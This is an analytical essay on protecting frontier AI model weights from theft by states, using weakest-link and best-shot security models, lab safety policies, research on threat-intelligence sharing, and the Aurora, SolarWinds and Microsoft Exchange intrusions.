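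The chances of success when the attacker's budget is 1 are:

| Defender's budget | 2 sites | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 50 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A lab that doubles its number of sites must double its protection budget to stay equally safe. This supports RAND's advice to keep copies of the weights in as few places as possible. A lab with a budget of 10 that moves its weights from ten sites to two raises its chance of preventing theft from 50% to 90% without spending more on protection.

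The game assumes one defender with one budget, which fits a single lab with several data centres much better than several competing labs. Five labs with budgets of 2 each would match the game's even split of 10 across five sites, which gives the defender a 75% chance of success. But suppose the same total is divided unevenly, with 2.4 for each of four labs and 0.4 for the fifth. If the state knows this and attacks only the fifth lab, the contest is 0.4 against 1 at a single site, and the formula gives the defender a 20% chance.

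A single defender in charge of all five labs would move money to the least-protected one until all five were equally secure. Separate companies have no arrangement for sharing security money, and if they did, the four richer labs would be paying to protect a competitor.

The game is also all or nothing, since losing one site counts the same as losing all five. Each side has to stay within its budget only on average, so it can sometimes overspend if it spends less at other times. This makes the mathematics much simpler, but a lab can't easily vary its spending on guards, buildings and secure chips in this way.

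### Defenders who learn from attacks

In Paarporn and Marden's model, the defender knows that every site is equally exposed. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore consider a defender who doesn't know which of its points are weakest. An attacker repeatedly targets the easiest way in, and each attack shows the defender what to fix next. Böhme and Moore find that a defender can rationally leave out some defences at first and add them after an attack, even when those defences work and don't depend on anyone else's choices. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the defender is and how much extra it costs to add defences later.

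For instance, suppose a company has five possible weak points, and fixing each one costs 1. Attackers will exploit only two of them, but the company doesn't know which. Fixing all five in advance costs 5. Waiting to fix the two points until they are attacked costs 2 plus the losses from both attacks, so waiting is cheaper if each attack costs less than 1.5.

That reasoning can work for payment card fraud, one of Böhme and Moore's cases, where a company suffers many limited losses and adjusts. It works badly for model weights, because the first successful attacker may take all of them and the lab can't get them back. A lab has to learn where it is weak from less damaging failures, such as a test by hired hackers, an intrusion that stops short of the weights, or an attack on another company.

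Similarly, if a group of labs can identify its least-protected member only by seeing which one loses its weights, the others learn too late to prevent that theft, though they may still prevent the next one.

### How well labs protect their weights now

Most of the public evidence concerns what labs have promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks and finds provisions on protecting weights in eleven of the policies. The promises differ a lot. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

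Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is among the more specific policies. It recommends levels of protection that rise with what a model can do:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Substantially help with severe biological, cyber or other attacks, or with harmful manipulation | SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
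| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 |

Of these levels, only SL4 covers state hackers. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it argues that security stricter than SL2 plus extra measures would probably hold back innovation too much. It adds that its actual security may often exceed these levels.

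AI Lab Watch reviewed the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the labs planned to reach only SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful models. It judged OpenAI's standard at the time to be too vague to test, and about SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic said it had implemented a standard that would stop most attackers, but the standard excluded insiders with certain kinds of access and state programmes that specifically targeted the company. These are one critic's readings of older documents, so they don't establish how the labs compare today.

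The labs' policies show weakest-link reasoning. Google writes that its precautions protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." It also says it may recommend less security for a model if publicly available models with weaker protection are about as capable. AI Lab Watch quotes similar provisions from the 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the developer whose lax safeguards prompted the change. In Varian's model, a lab likewise has no reason to exceed the group's minimum level of protection.

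Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes press reports that an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The intruder apparently didn't get training data or algorithms.

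OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach but did not disclose it publicly. Brundage points out that a company may suffer a hack that the public never hears about. A state that had stolen weights would also have strong reasons to hide the theft. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that labs' protection is adequate, and it can't be used to estimate figures like the 2% and 30% in the example.

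### Could any lab keep out the most capable states?

One objection to a security floor is that no lab can withstand a determined attack by a top state, so raising the minimum would change little. Suppose such a state has a 95% chance of stealing the model from the weak lab and an 80% chance at each of the other four. If it attacks all five and the outcomes are independent, it is more than 99.9% likely to get at least one model. Raising the weak lab to the others' level would still leave that chance above 99.9%.

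This view has a lot of support. Brundage, who rejects it overall, lists in its favour the theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US government and the sabotage of Iran's heavily guarded Natanz uranium plant. An attacker needs only one of many possible ways in, and a lab can't fully check the hardware, software and people it depends on. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

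Much would have to change to meet the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The weights would sit in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Only approved and signed software could run there, and physical limits on outgoing data would hold even if other defences failed. Most commercial AI chips don't meet the standard's requirements, and chip makers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between sites can be made secure. If the links can't be secured, labs might have to move data between sites on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several locations.

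Brundage replies that weights are unusually well suited to protection because the files are very large and most people who use or study a model never need direct access to them. If a lab limited an enclave's outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take at least 23 days. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people rely on them. He concedes that many research ideas would be too costly to protect, since employees can carry them away in their heads.

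Brundage proposes making it much more expensive to steal weights than to recreate the model. That standard is easier to meet than perfect security, though it rises with the cost of training. He cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the malware used at Natanz, and expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they didn't already. A billion-dollar attack could still be worthwhile for a state that would have to spend several billion to build the same model, or that couldn't get enough advanced chips to train it at all.

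Raising the cost of theft can matter even when it doesn't deter the richest attacker. Suppose three states would pay up to $50 million, $300 million and $1 billion for a frontier model, and stealing one from the least-protected lab costs $20 million. Raising that cost to $100 million deters the first state, and raising it to $400 million deters the first two. The third state can still steal a model, but each attempt uses up more of its budget and its best hackers' time. It may also succeed later, when open models have closed part of the gap with the stolen model.

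Paarporn and Marden's formula seems to support an even stronger conclusion, that defensive spending is most productive when the attacker has the advantage. With five sites and an attacker's budget of 1, each additional unit of defence raises the defender's chance of success by 10 percentage points until the defender's budget reaches 5. Raising that budget from 10 to 11 adds only about 2 points.

But a defender with a small budget gets that result by leaving all its sites undefended at some times and protecting them heavily at others, without the attacker knowing which. A real lab's protection is more or less fixed, and a state that can see how strong it is can spend slightly more to defeat it. Against that state, extra security may achieve nothing until it costs more to defeat than the weights are worth. The case for raising minimum security is therefore stronger against mid-level states,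 and against top states that are unsure how well a lab is protected, than against a top state that has good information and will pay almost any price.

Supporters of state-proof security mostly accept that labs don't have it yet. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility. AI Lab Watch thinks labs should prepare now, because reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. It expects SL5 to slow development so much that no company will adopt it alone.

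Some labs will accept a limited delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. But if one of the four strong labs in the original example used a delay to halve its risk of theft, the group's risk would fall from 35.4% to 34.8% at best, and that lab's competitors would have gained six weeks.

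## Does one lab's detection of a state campaign protect the others?

Suppose a state has broken into two labs, and the first lab's security team finds the intruders. That discovery doesn't protect the second lab by itself. It helps only at the end of a chain:

1. The campaign touches a lab.
2. That lab notices it.
3. Its analysts extract indicators from what they find.
4. The lab shares the indicators.
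5. Other labs receive them in time.
6. Those labs search their own systems and act on the results.

Noticing the campaign is the only best-shot task, because one skilled team can do it for every lab, provided the campaign reaches that team's lab. No lab can search another's systems, so the effect of a warning at each lab depends on that lab's own staff.

### Five labs and one campaign

Suppose one lab has a 60% chance of noticing a campaign on its own network and four others have a 20% chance each. If the state attacks all five with the same tools and the labs detect independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8⁴), or 83.6%. If the best lab notices everything a weaker lab would, the chance is 60%. If the state attacks only one of the weaker labs, the chance is 20%.

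| How the state attacks | Chance that a lab notices | If the best lab goes from 60% to 80% | If all four weaker labs go from 20% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, independent detection | 83.6% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| All five, fully correlated detection | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| One weaker lab only | 20% | 20% | 40% |

When the state attacks every lab, improving detection at the best lab is a good use of money. If labs detect attacks independently, raising the best lab's detection rate by 20 percentage points adds 8.2 points to the chance that at least one lab detects the campaign, while the same improvement at a weaker lab adds 4.1. Real labs probably fall between the first two rows, since labs that buy the same monitoring software will tend to miss the same things.

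A state that knows which lab has the best detection team has a reason to avoid that lab. If it attacks only a weaker lab instead, improving the best team doesn't raise the chance of discovery. This displacement makes detection a weakest-link problem too. If only three of the four weaker labs improve, the state can attack the fourth and still face only a 20% chance of discovery.

The state's choice also depends on what it gains from each extra target. In the earlier example of theft from five labs, attacking all of them instead of only the weakest raised the chance of getting a model from 30% to 35.4%. If the weakest lab is also one of the poor detectors in this section's example, attacking all five would raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 83.6%. A state that wants to stay hidden would probably attack only the weakest lab. It has more reason to attack several labs if each has research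 the others lack, or if it can get into all of them through software they share.

### From noticing to acting

Each step after detection loses some of the benefit. Suppose at least one lab notices 83.6% of campaigns, and extracting indicators, sharing them, delivering them in time and acting on them each succeed 80% of the time. A lab that relies on the warning is then protected in 34% of campaigns (0.836 × 0.8⁴). Raising the best lab's detection rate from 60% to 80% increases this to 38%. If the receiving lab instead always acted on the warning, its protection would rise to 43%.

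In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues traced these losses among security companies. They wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously and sent one to each of 30 vendors. When run, each program contacted a unique web address, which showed the researchers who had run it and where it had come from. About 67% of the vendors' submissions led to an analysis, but only 17% of vendors shared what they extracted. More than half of the indicators each vendor produced stayed with that vendor.

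Detection spread unevenly between files and web addresses. VirusTotal is a service that checks suspicious files with more than 70 antivirus products. An average of 27.5 flagged the program as malicious, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted. A defender watching network traffic would therefore have missed a threat whose file many antivirus companies already recognised.

Galloway and colleagues also measured delays. The first analysis almost always happened within 30 minutes, but one antivirus company seems to have waited about two days before passing on the program it had received. Services that block dangerous web addresses often acted within a day, while the companies that register addresses took 8 to 11 days to suspend them.

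Whether a warning after 11 days comes too late depends partly on how tightly the lab receiving it limits outgoing data. At the earlier limit of one megabyte per second, copying the weights takes about 23 days, so a warning on day 11 could still interrupt the theft. At 100 megabytes per second, copying them takes less than six hours.

Receiving a warning also creates work. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations pay for threat intelligence (information about attackers). Most cared more about whether a source wasted their analysts' time than about whether it missed threats. The head of security operations at an internet provider said that one paid source had "negative value" because most of its alarms were false. An analyst at a bank tended to ignore constant emails from a trusted group, but would look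 into messages from a source that wrote twice a year.

Recipients have to judge which warnings to trust. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing on lists of supposedly malicious addresses, so a company that automatically blocked everything listed would disrupt its own staff's work. Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts for *The “Big Beast to Tackle”* and report that many organisations may struggle to judge warnings systematically.

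Even a perfect warning can leave a weakest-link problem if the state needs only one copy of a model. Suppose the best lab warns the other four. Three of them each have a 90% chance of finding and removing the intruders in time, and the fourth has a 30% chance. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9³ × 0.3, or about 22%. The lab that handles warnings worst lowers that chance the most.

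### How long a warning stays useful

Attackers can rent new internet addresses within minutes. They can change a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, just as easily by altering the file slightly. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. They also collected about six million items shared by ten public sources between 2014 and 2023. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in those sources by the day they reached VirusTotal, but malware signatures arrived much more slowly. Many of those signatures probably described files that the attackers had already stopped using.

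Some indicators stay listed longer. When Li and colleagues compared lists from two periods about two years apart, more than 40% of the entries on three malware lists had also been there in the earlier period. Most lists of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, had no entries in common between the two periods. The repeated entries may be ones that nobody removed, so they don't show that attackers were still using those addresses. Most of these lists also cover common, indiscriminate attacks, whereas a state that wants one lab's weights has more reason to set up new addresses.

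Attackers' behaviour is harder to change than their addresses. A state may switch addresses between victims but still use the same method to steal a password, give itself more access and hide the data it copies. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) examined 667 reports on attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The reports contained 10,370 mentions of 452 different techniques, an average of about 23 mentions each. A lab that learns to recognise one technique may catch several later campaigns.

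Common techniques are less useful for identifying who is behind an intrusion. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) reports that only 119 of the hacking groups studied, or 14.7%, have a technique not recorded for any other group. A lab can remove an intruder without knowing who it is. But many techniques resemble the ordinary work of system administrators, so searching for them takes an analyst longer than checking a list of addresses.

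Organisations mostly share indicators that expire. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data that Jin and colleagues collected, and only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack. More than half described the threat in ordinary prose, which someone would have to turn into a search. AI labs publish some behavioural information. Anthropic mapped to ATT&CK the techniques of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These people were misusing its models rather than breaking into its network, but a lab could describe an intrusion in the same way.

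Automation may further shorten the life of addresses and files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly using autonomous systems of several AI agents. Such systems could make it easy to prepare different files and addresses for every victim. A warning that lists only what the first victim saw would then help the second very little.

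Publishing a warning can also make it useful for less time, because the attacker may read it and then change tools, hide more carefully or hurry to finish copying the weights. According to Bouwman and colleagues, threat intelligence vendors typically vet their customers so that attackers can't easily see what the vendors have detected. Attackers also study the defenders' shared tools. Over 90 days in early 2025, Galloway and colleagues found more than 800 programs on VirusTotal that contained addresses of known analysis systems, evidence that their makers were trying to evade analysis.

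Publication also has a benefit, since attackers lose time and money replacing their tools and addresses. Bouwman and colleagues quote an executive at the security company CrowdStrike who claimed that detection on a single machine forces an attacker to scrap "all of your offensive infrastructure". That would be powerful best-shot protection, but it requires the defender to find most of the infrastructure.

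A lab can get some of both benefits by warning the other labs privately, giving them time to search their systems, and publishing later. The delay leaves everyone else exposed for longer.

### Do good detectors find the same things?

Comparisons between sources of threat intelligence suggest that one team rarely finds everything the others find, as it would if it were the best at everything.

Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading threat intelligence vendors, in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The two vendors published 420,173 indicators with their reports between 2013 and 2018. Both claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but for those groups, on average, only 2.8% of internet addresses, 4.0% of domain names and 2.5% of file hashes appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap for any group was 21%. When both vendors listed an indicator,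 the slower one listed it more than a month later on average, though this comparison covers only 44 indicators.

Free and cheaper sources show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues followed 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of file hashes from December 2017 to July 2018. They grouped the addresses by type of attack and counted how many appeared on only one list:

| Type of address | Share found on only one list |
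|---|---|
| Scanning other computers for weaknesses | 73% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | 88% |
| Malware, botnets, exploits and spam | over 97% |

Low overlap could mean that each list covers its own area well. To check, Li and colleagues used a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses, where almost any visitor is suspicious. In three months, about 20.7 million different addresses scanned the block. All the scanning lists together contained only 1.7% of them. The lists covered about 10% of the larger scanners, which had probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day.

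Newer studies also show low overlap. Jin and colleagues found that providers had in common only 4.1% of the items they shared. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,308 public reports from two decades and found little overlap between vendors, whose coverage focused heavily on certain regions and industries. But a few core providers could give a broad picture, and each further source added less.

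A standard method for estimating animal populations gives a rough idea of how much the paid vendors missed. In the second half of 2018, one vendor listed 13% of a second vendor's indicators, and the second listed 1.3% of the first's. If both had sampled the same set of indicators at random, the first would have found about 13% of the set, the second about 1.3%, and the two together about 14%. The real coverage could be much higher, because vendors with different customers see different attacks, which lowers the overlap even if each vendor serves its own customers well.

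Detection looks far better when we count attacks instead of indicators. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 confirmed attacks on hospitals, energy companies and other critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Two classes of public source produced a relevant signal for 92.6% of the attacks, and three classes did so for 96.3%. These results seem to support relying on a few good detectors.

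These figures overstate how useful the sources are, though. The most useful class pools the research of many leading vendors, so it doesn't represent one team. A signal counted even if it appeared after the attack. And Emeksiz and colleagues left out any attack unless some public source had produced a linked signal by the day it happened.

Still, both sets of results can be right, because a defender may need only one match to discover an intrusion. Suppose a shared list contains 4% of the addresses that a hacking group uses. If the group picks 50 of its addresses at random to attack a lab, the chance that at least one is on the list is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. If it picks five, the chance is 18%. If it uses new addresses for every victim, the chance is zero. Low overlap therefore matters more against a careful state than against a careless attacker that reuses its infrastructure.

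None of these studies covers AI labs. Labs facing the same campaign might overlap more in what they find than vendors with thousands of different customers do. But the evidence favours several good teams that see different activity over a single excellent one. One bank interviewed by Bouwman and colleagues had asked four vendors about an advanced group it was facing. One vendor had nothing, one was wrong, and two were right. The bank could tell which were right only because it had its own observations.

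### Campaigns that no single lab can recognise

The discussion so far has assumed that at least one lab could in principle recognise the campaign on its own. But a careful state may leave so little evidence at each lab that none of them can. Suppose an odd kind of login happens for innocent reasons at any given lab in one week out of ten. A lab that sees one has little reason to investigate. If the innocent logins at the five labs are independent, all five labs will see one in the same week only once in 100,000 weeks on average. Anyone who compared the labs' records and found such a week would have good reason to be suspicious, though they would first have to rule out a shared cause such as a software update.

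Detection then depends on how many labs record their fragment and hand it over. Suppose recognising a campaign takes at least three fragments, and the five labs collect theirs with the same chances as before, 60% at one lab and 20% at each of the others. The chance of getting three or more is 11.9%. Raising the best lab's chance by 40 percentage points, to 100%, increases this to 18.1%. Dividing the same 40 points equally among the four weaker labs instead increases it to 24.2%.

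If a single fragment had been enough, perfecting the best lab would have been the better choice, because it would make detection certain, while spreading the improvement would give a 90.4% chance. Because detection takes more than one fragment, pooling is closer to a total-effort good than to a best-shot one. The exception is comparing the fragments, which one capable team can do for everybody once it has them.

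The experiment by Galloway and colleagues shows how easily evidence of a single campaign gets separated. When someone ran one of their programs, it left a second program on the computer, as much real malware does. Most vendors ran only the first. Sometimes one vendor extracted the second program and another analysed it, so the companies together learned more than any did alone. But the record of which program had produced which often got lost, making it harder to see that both belonged to the same campaign.

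Pooling also requires more from the labs than sharing indicators does. A lab that shares an indicator already knows that something is wrong, but to pool fragments it has to hand over records of events that are probably innocent. Those records may reveal how its network is built or what its staff are doing.

### Sharing within a closed group

Labs are more likely to share such details with a few trusted companies than with the public. A closed group also makes it harder for the attacker to read the warnings. But it makes detection a club good, which only members benefit from. Threat intelligence already works largely this way. *Sharing Is Caring*, by Jesus, Bains and Chang, describes a field that operates in silos and mostly serves large organisations. It says specialist companies have a commercial interest in not sharing intelligence publicly fast enough to be useful.

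Members of sharing communities can learn a good deal from each other. A security team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that other companies in the sector quite often had information before its paid vendors did. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community of more than 4,000 members that collected suspicious web domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains on the community's overall list, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community contributed most on the threat that had brought its members together, which is encouraging for a group of labs concerned with one kind of theft.

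Membership may also lead labs to do less themselves. *Modeling Internet Security Investments* (Pal and Hui, 2011) considers best-shot investments that protect only the investor and those directly linked to it. In its model, participants with more links choose to invest less and end up better off. A lab that receives warnings from everyone might similarly cut back on its own monitoring.

Skilled labs could make this worse. *Are Security Experts Useful?*, by Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, models a best-shot game with naive players, who protect themselves whenever their own expected loss exceeds the cost, and experts, who consider what the others will probably do. Suppose there are five players, each player's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and protection costs 0.3. If all five are naive, the chance that nobody buys protection is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If four are experts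 who don't know each other's losses, all four rely on the naive player to buy it, and the chance that nobody does rises to 30%.

When the experts do know each other's losses, the one with the most at stake pays for protection if the naive player doesn't, and the chance of having no protection falls back to 0.2%. Members of a sharing group could therefore tell each other what they monitor and how much they spend on it, so that no lab wrongly assumes another is watching.

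Closed groups are a larger problem for the labs left out. Suppose the best lab in the original example forms a group with three of the weaker ones, and the state attacks all five labs. The members' combined chance of noticing is 79.5%, compared with 83.6% if everyone shared. Leaving out the fifth lab lowers their chance by only about four percentage points, but that lab is left with its own 20% chance. The members may therefore see little reason to admit it, especially if they don't trust it to keep warnings secret. Yet the excluded lab may be the one that most needs the warning if a government is trying to keep frontier models from a hostile state.

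## What happened when one victim detected an intrusion that had reached many?

In three well-documented cases, one victim of a suspected state campaign discovered the intruders, and many other victims then learned that the same attackers had reached them. Google made such a discovery in 2009, the security company FireEye in 2020 and the US State Department in 2023. Each discovery helped other organisations, but came after the attackers had stolen something from the victim that made it.

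### Google and the Aurora intrusions

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. About four weeks later, on January 12, it published *A new approach to China* (2010), which disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, in industries including finance, media and chemicals. Google was still notifying those companies at the time. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

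Google didn't explain how it noticed the intruders or how long they had been inside. It believed that one of their main aims was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had failed to do so. They apparently got into only two accounts, where they could see subject lines but not the contents of emails. They had already taken intellectual property before the warning.

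Some of what investigators learned from Aurora stayed useful for years. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group behind it wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how they managed the cryptographic keys. The board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, also reports that Google later linked this group to the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

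The board found that every other major cloud company had by then worked to protect its systems against this kind of attack, but Microsoft had not made doing so enough of a priority. Google's discovery had been public for 13 years. Even when one company's detection informs a whole industry, each company still has to rebuild its own systems.

### FireEye and SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into the company and tampered with the process that turns its source code into a finished product. Witnesses described the operation at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). In October 2019 the attackers rehearsed by inserting harmless code. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out updates containing a hidden implant, which gave the attackers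 access to the network of anyone who installed them. About 17,000 to 18,000 organisations downloaded the updates.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the committee that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency. Microsoft estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker of about that size in their draft standard for SL5.

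FireEye, which investigates break-ins for other companies, was one of the organisations that the attackers went on to exploit. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), FireEye's then chief executive explains that this often happens when a popular new phone comes out. But staff found that the employee hadn't registered a new phone.

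FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. After following almost every other lead, they took apart the SolarWinds software, which contained 3,500 executable files and over a million lines of low-level code, and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published indicators the next day, about nine months after the first infected update. The intruders had spent "several months" in FireEye's network, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, although they were active for only a few hours at a time.

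This is the closest of the three cases to a pure best-shot good. Because the same implant had gone to every customer, all of them could use one team's analysis to learn what to look for. FireEye also found a kill switch in the malicious code and used it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. Sharing only the attackers' internet addresses would have helped much less. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the attackers controlled their operation from different addresses for each victim.

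The attackers had gone beyond the implant at only about 60 organisations by Microsoft's count, or about 100 by the government's. The warning apparently came before the attackers had used the implant at more than 99% of the organisations that had downloaded it, but too late to prevent the intrusion at the rest. Switching off the implant didn't remove attackers who were already inside, and at FireEye they had quickly stolen credentials that let them log in as employees. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said some victims didn't use SolarWinds software, so looking for the implant would not have helped them.

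The organisations that the warning protected best were therefore mostly ones that the attackers had chosen not to enter or had not yet entered. If a state used a similar method to reach frontier models, it would presumably enter the labs first and leave thousands of other companies for later. A discovery by one of those companies could then come too late to protect the labs.

### The State Department and Microsoft's email service

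In 2023 a hacking group that the Cyber Safety Review Board associates with China had a stolen Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which prove to a system that a user is allowed in. A separate flaw let tokens signed with the key work for almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

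The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's email on June 15. The next day, it received several alerts from a rule that its analysts had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of every time a person or program opened an email. Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

Detecting the intrusion required studying the log closely, which few of the organisations that paid for it did. State's analysts had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. Their rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but they investigated it and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

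Microsoft then identified 21 other affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. On June 24 it invalidated the stolen key, which it believes ended the group's access to all of these accounts. Victims benefited even if they had noticed nothing and received no warning, because Microsoft could act for all of them. The hackers almost immediately tried to get back in by phishing (tricking users into giving up their login details).

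AI labs that keep their weights on their own isolated machines have no company in Microsoft's position. The closest equivalent would be a cloud provider or software supplier that several labs share. Such a company could block an attack for all its customers at once, but a state could also reach all of them through it.

The earliest access Microsoft found was on May 15, but the standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun sooner. The hackers read some mailboxes for at least six weeks before losing access, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion on June 23, but hackers had been accessing its data since at least June 6.

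Many individual victims learned of the intrusion much later. Microsoft began notifying them around July 4 by text message, email and other means, but some told the FBI that they had ignored the notices as possible spam. Congressman Don Bacon found Microsoft's email suspicious and changed his password without using its link. He didn't learn that someone had read his email until the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

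Organisations that did believe the warning often couldn't investigate what had happened. Microsoft switched on the premium log for the Commerce Department, but the log covered only activity from that point on. British victims also lacked the records they needed. CISA, the US federal cybersecurity agency, recreated how the hackers had taken the emails and concluded that the theft would inevitably have left traces in the premium log. A warning is therefore much more useful to an organisation that was already keeping good records when the intrusion began.

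The case also offers some support for the CrowdStrike executive's claim that exposing attackers' infrastructure hurts them. Microsoft told the board that the group had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks. Microsoft believed an earlier disruption had forced the group to switch to simpler infrastructure, which was easier to identify once someone had discovered the intrusion.

### How much time the warnings saved

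In the two cases with known dates, the attackers gained more time from slow detection than from slow sharing.

| Campaign | From first known access to detection | From detection to warning others |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not public | Notices still going out after about four weeks |
| SolarWinds | About eight months after the first infected update | Two to three weeks |
| Microsoft email | About one month | Three days for the first organisation, more than two weeks for individuals |

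FireEye couldn't have published its indicators on the day it saw the strange phone registration, because it hadn't yet found the implant. Publishing that day would have gained the other victims two or three weeks. If anyone had found the implant in the first infected update, those victims would have gained about nine months.

Delays this long would be very harmful to a lab. In the Microsoft case, 32 days passed between the hackers' first known access and State's call. Copying the weights would take only 23 days at the earlier limit of one megabyte per second. The limit would have to be about 0.1 megabytes per second for copying to take eight months, the length of the delay in the SolarWinds case. These figures are only a rough guide, because a thief would also need time to find the weights and get access to them.

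### Who turned out to be the best detector

Google, FireEye and the State Department each found the attackers on their own networks or in their own accounts. If the attackers had avoided them, their skill at detection might have helped no one. This fits the earlier example in which a state avoids the lab with the best detection team.

FireEye had unusual investigative skill, and State had skilled analysts and a better log, but neither was obviously the best-equipped defender. Warner noted that the US government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft learned of the intrusion into its email service from a customer, although anyone asked in 2022 would probably have named Microsoft as the most likely to catch such an attack.

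The best-shot rule seems to favour funding the best defender, who would have been hard to identify in advance in these cases. State was better than Microsoft at one task, noticing unusual access to its own mailboxes. That strengthens the earlier case for several good teams over a single excellent one.

Large technology companies were still essential after the first discovery. The State Department knew only about its own accounts, and Microsoft was the only organisation that could identify most of the other victims. In the SolarWinds case, Microsoft could see the attackers only once they reached its customers' cloud services. The organisation that is best at finding the first trace of an intrusion may be unable to find the other victims, or vice versa.

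### Distillation campaigns against several labs

The nearest public equivalent for AI labs involves distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The companies accused of it send enormous numbers of questions to US models through the same subscriptions and interfaces as ordinary customers, often with false accounts. This breaks the labs' terms of use but doesn't involve entering their internal networks or stealing their weights, so we can learn little from it about whether the labs would notice a thief who did.

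In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models.

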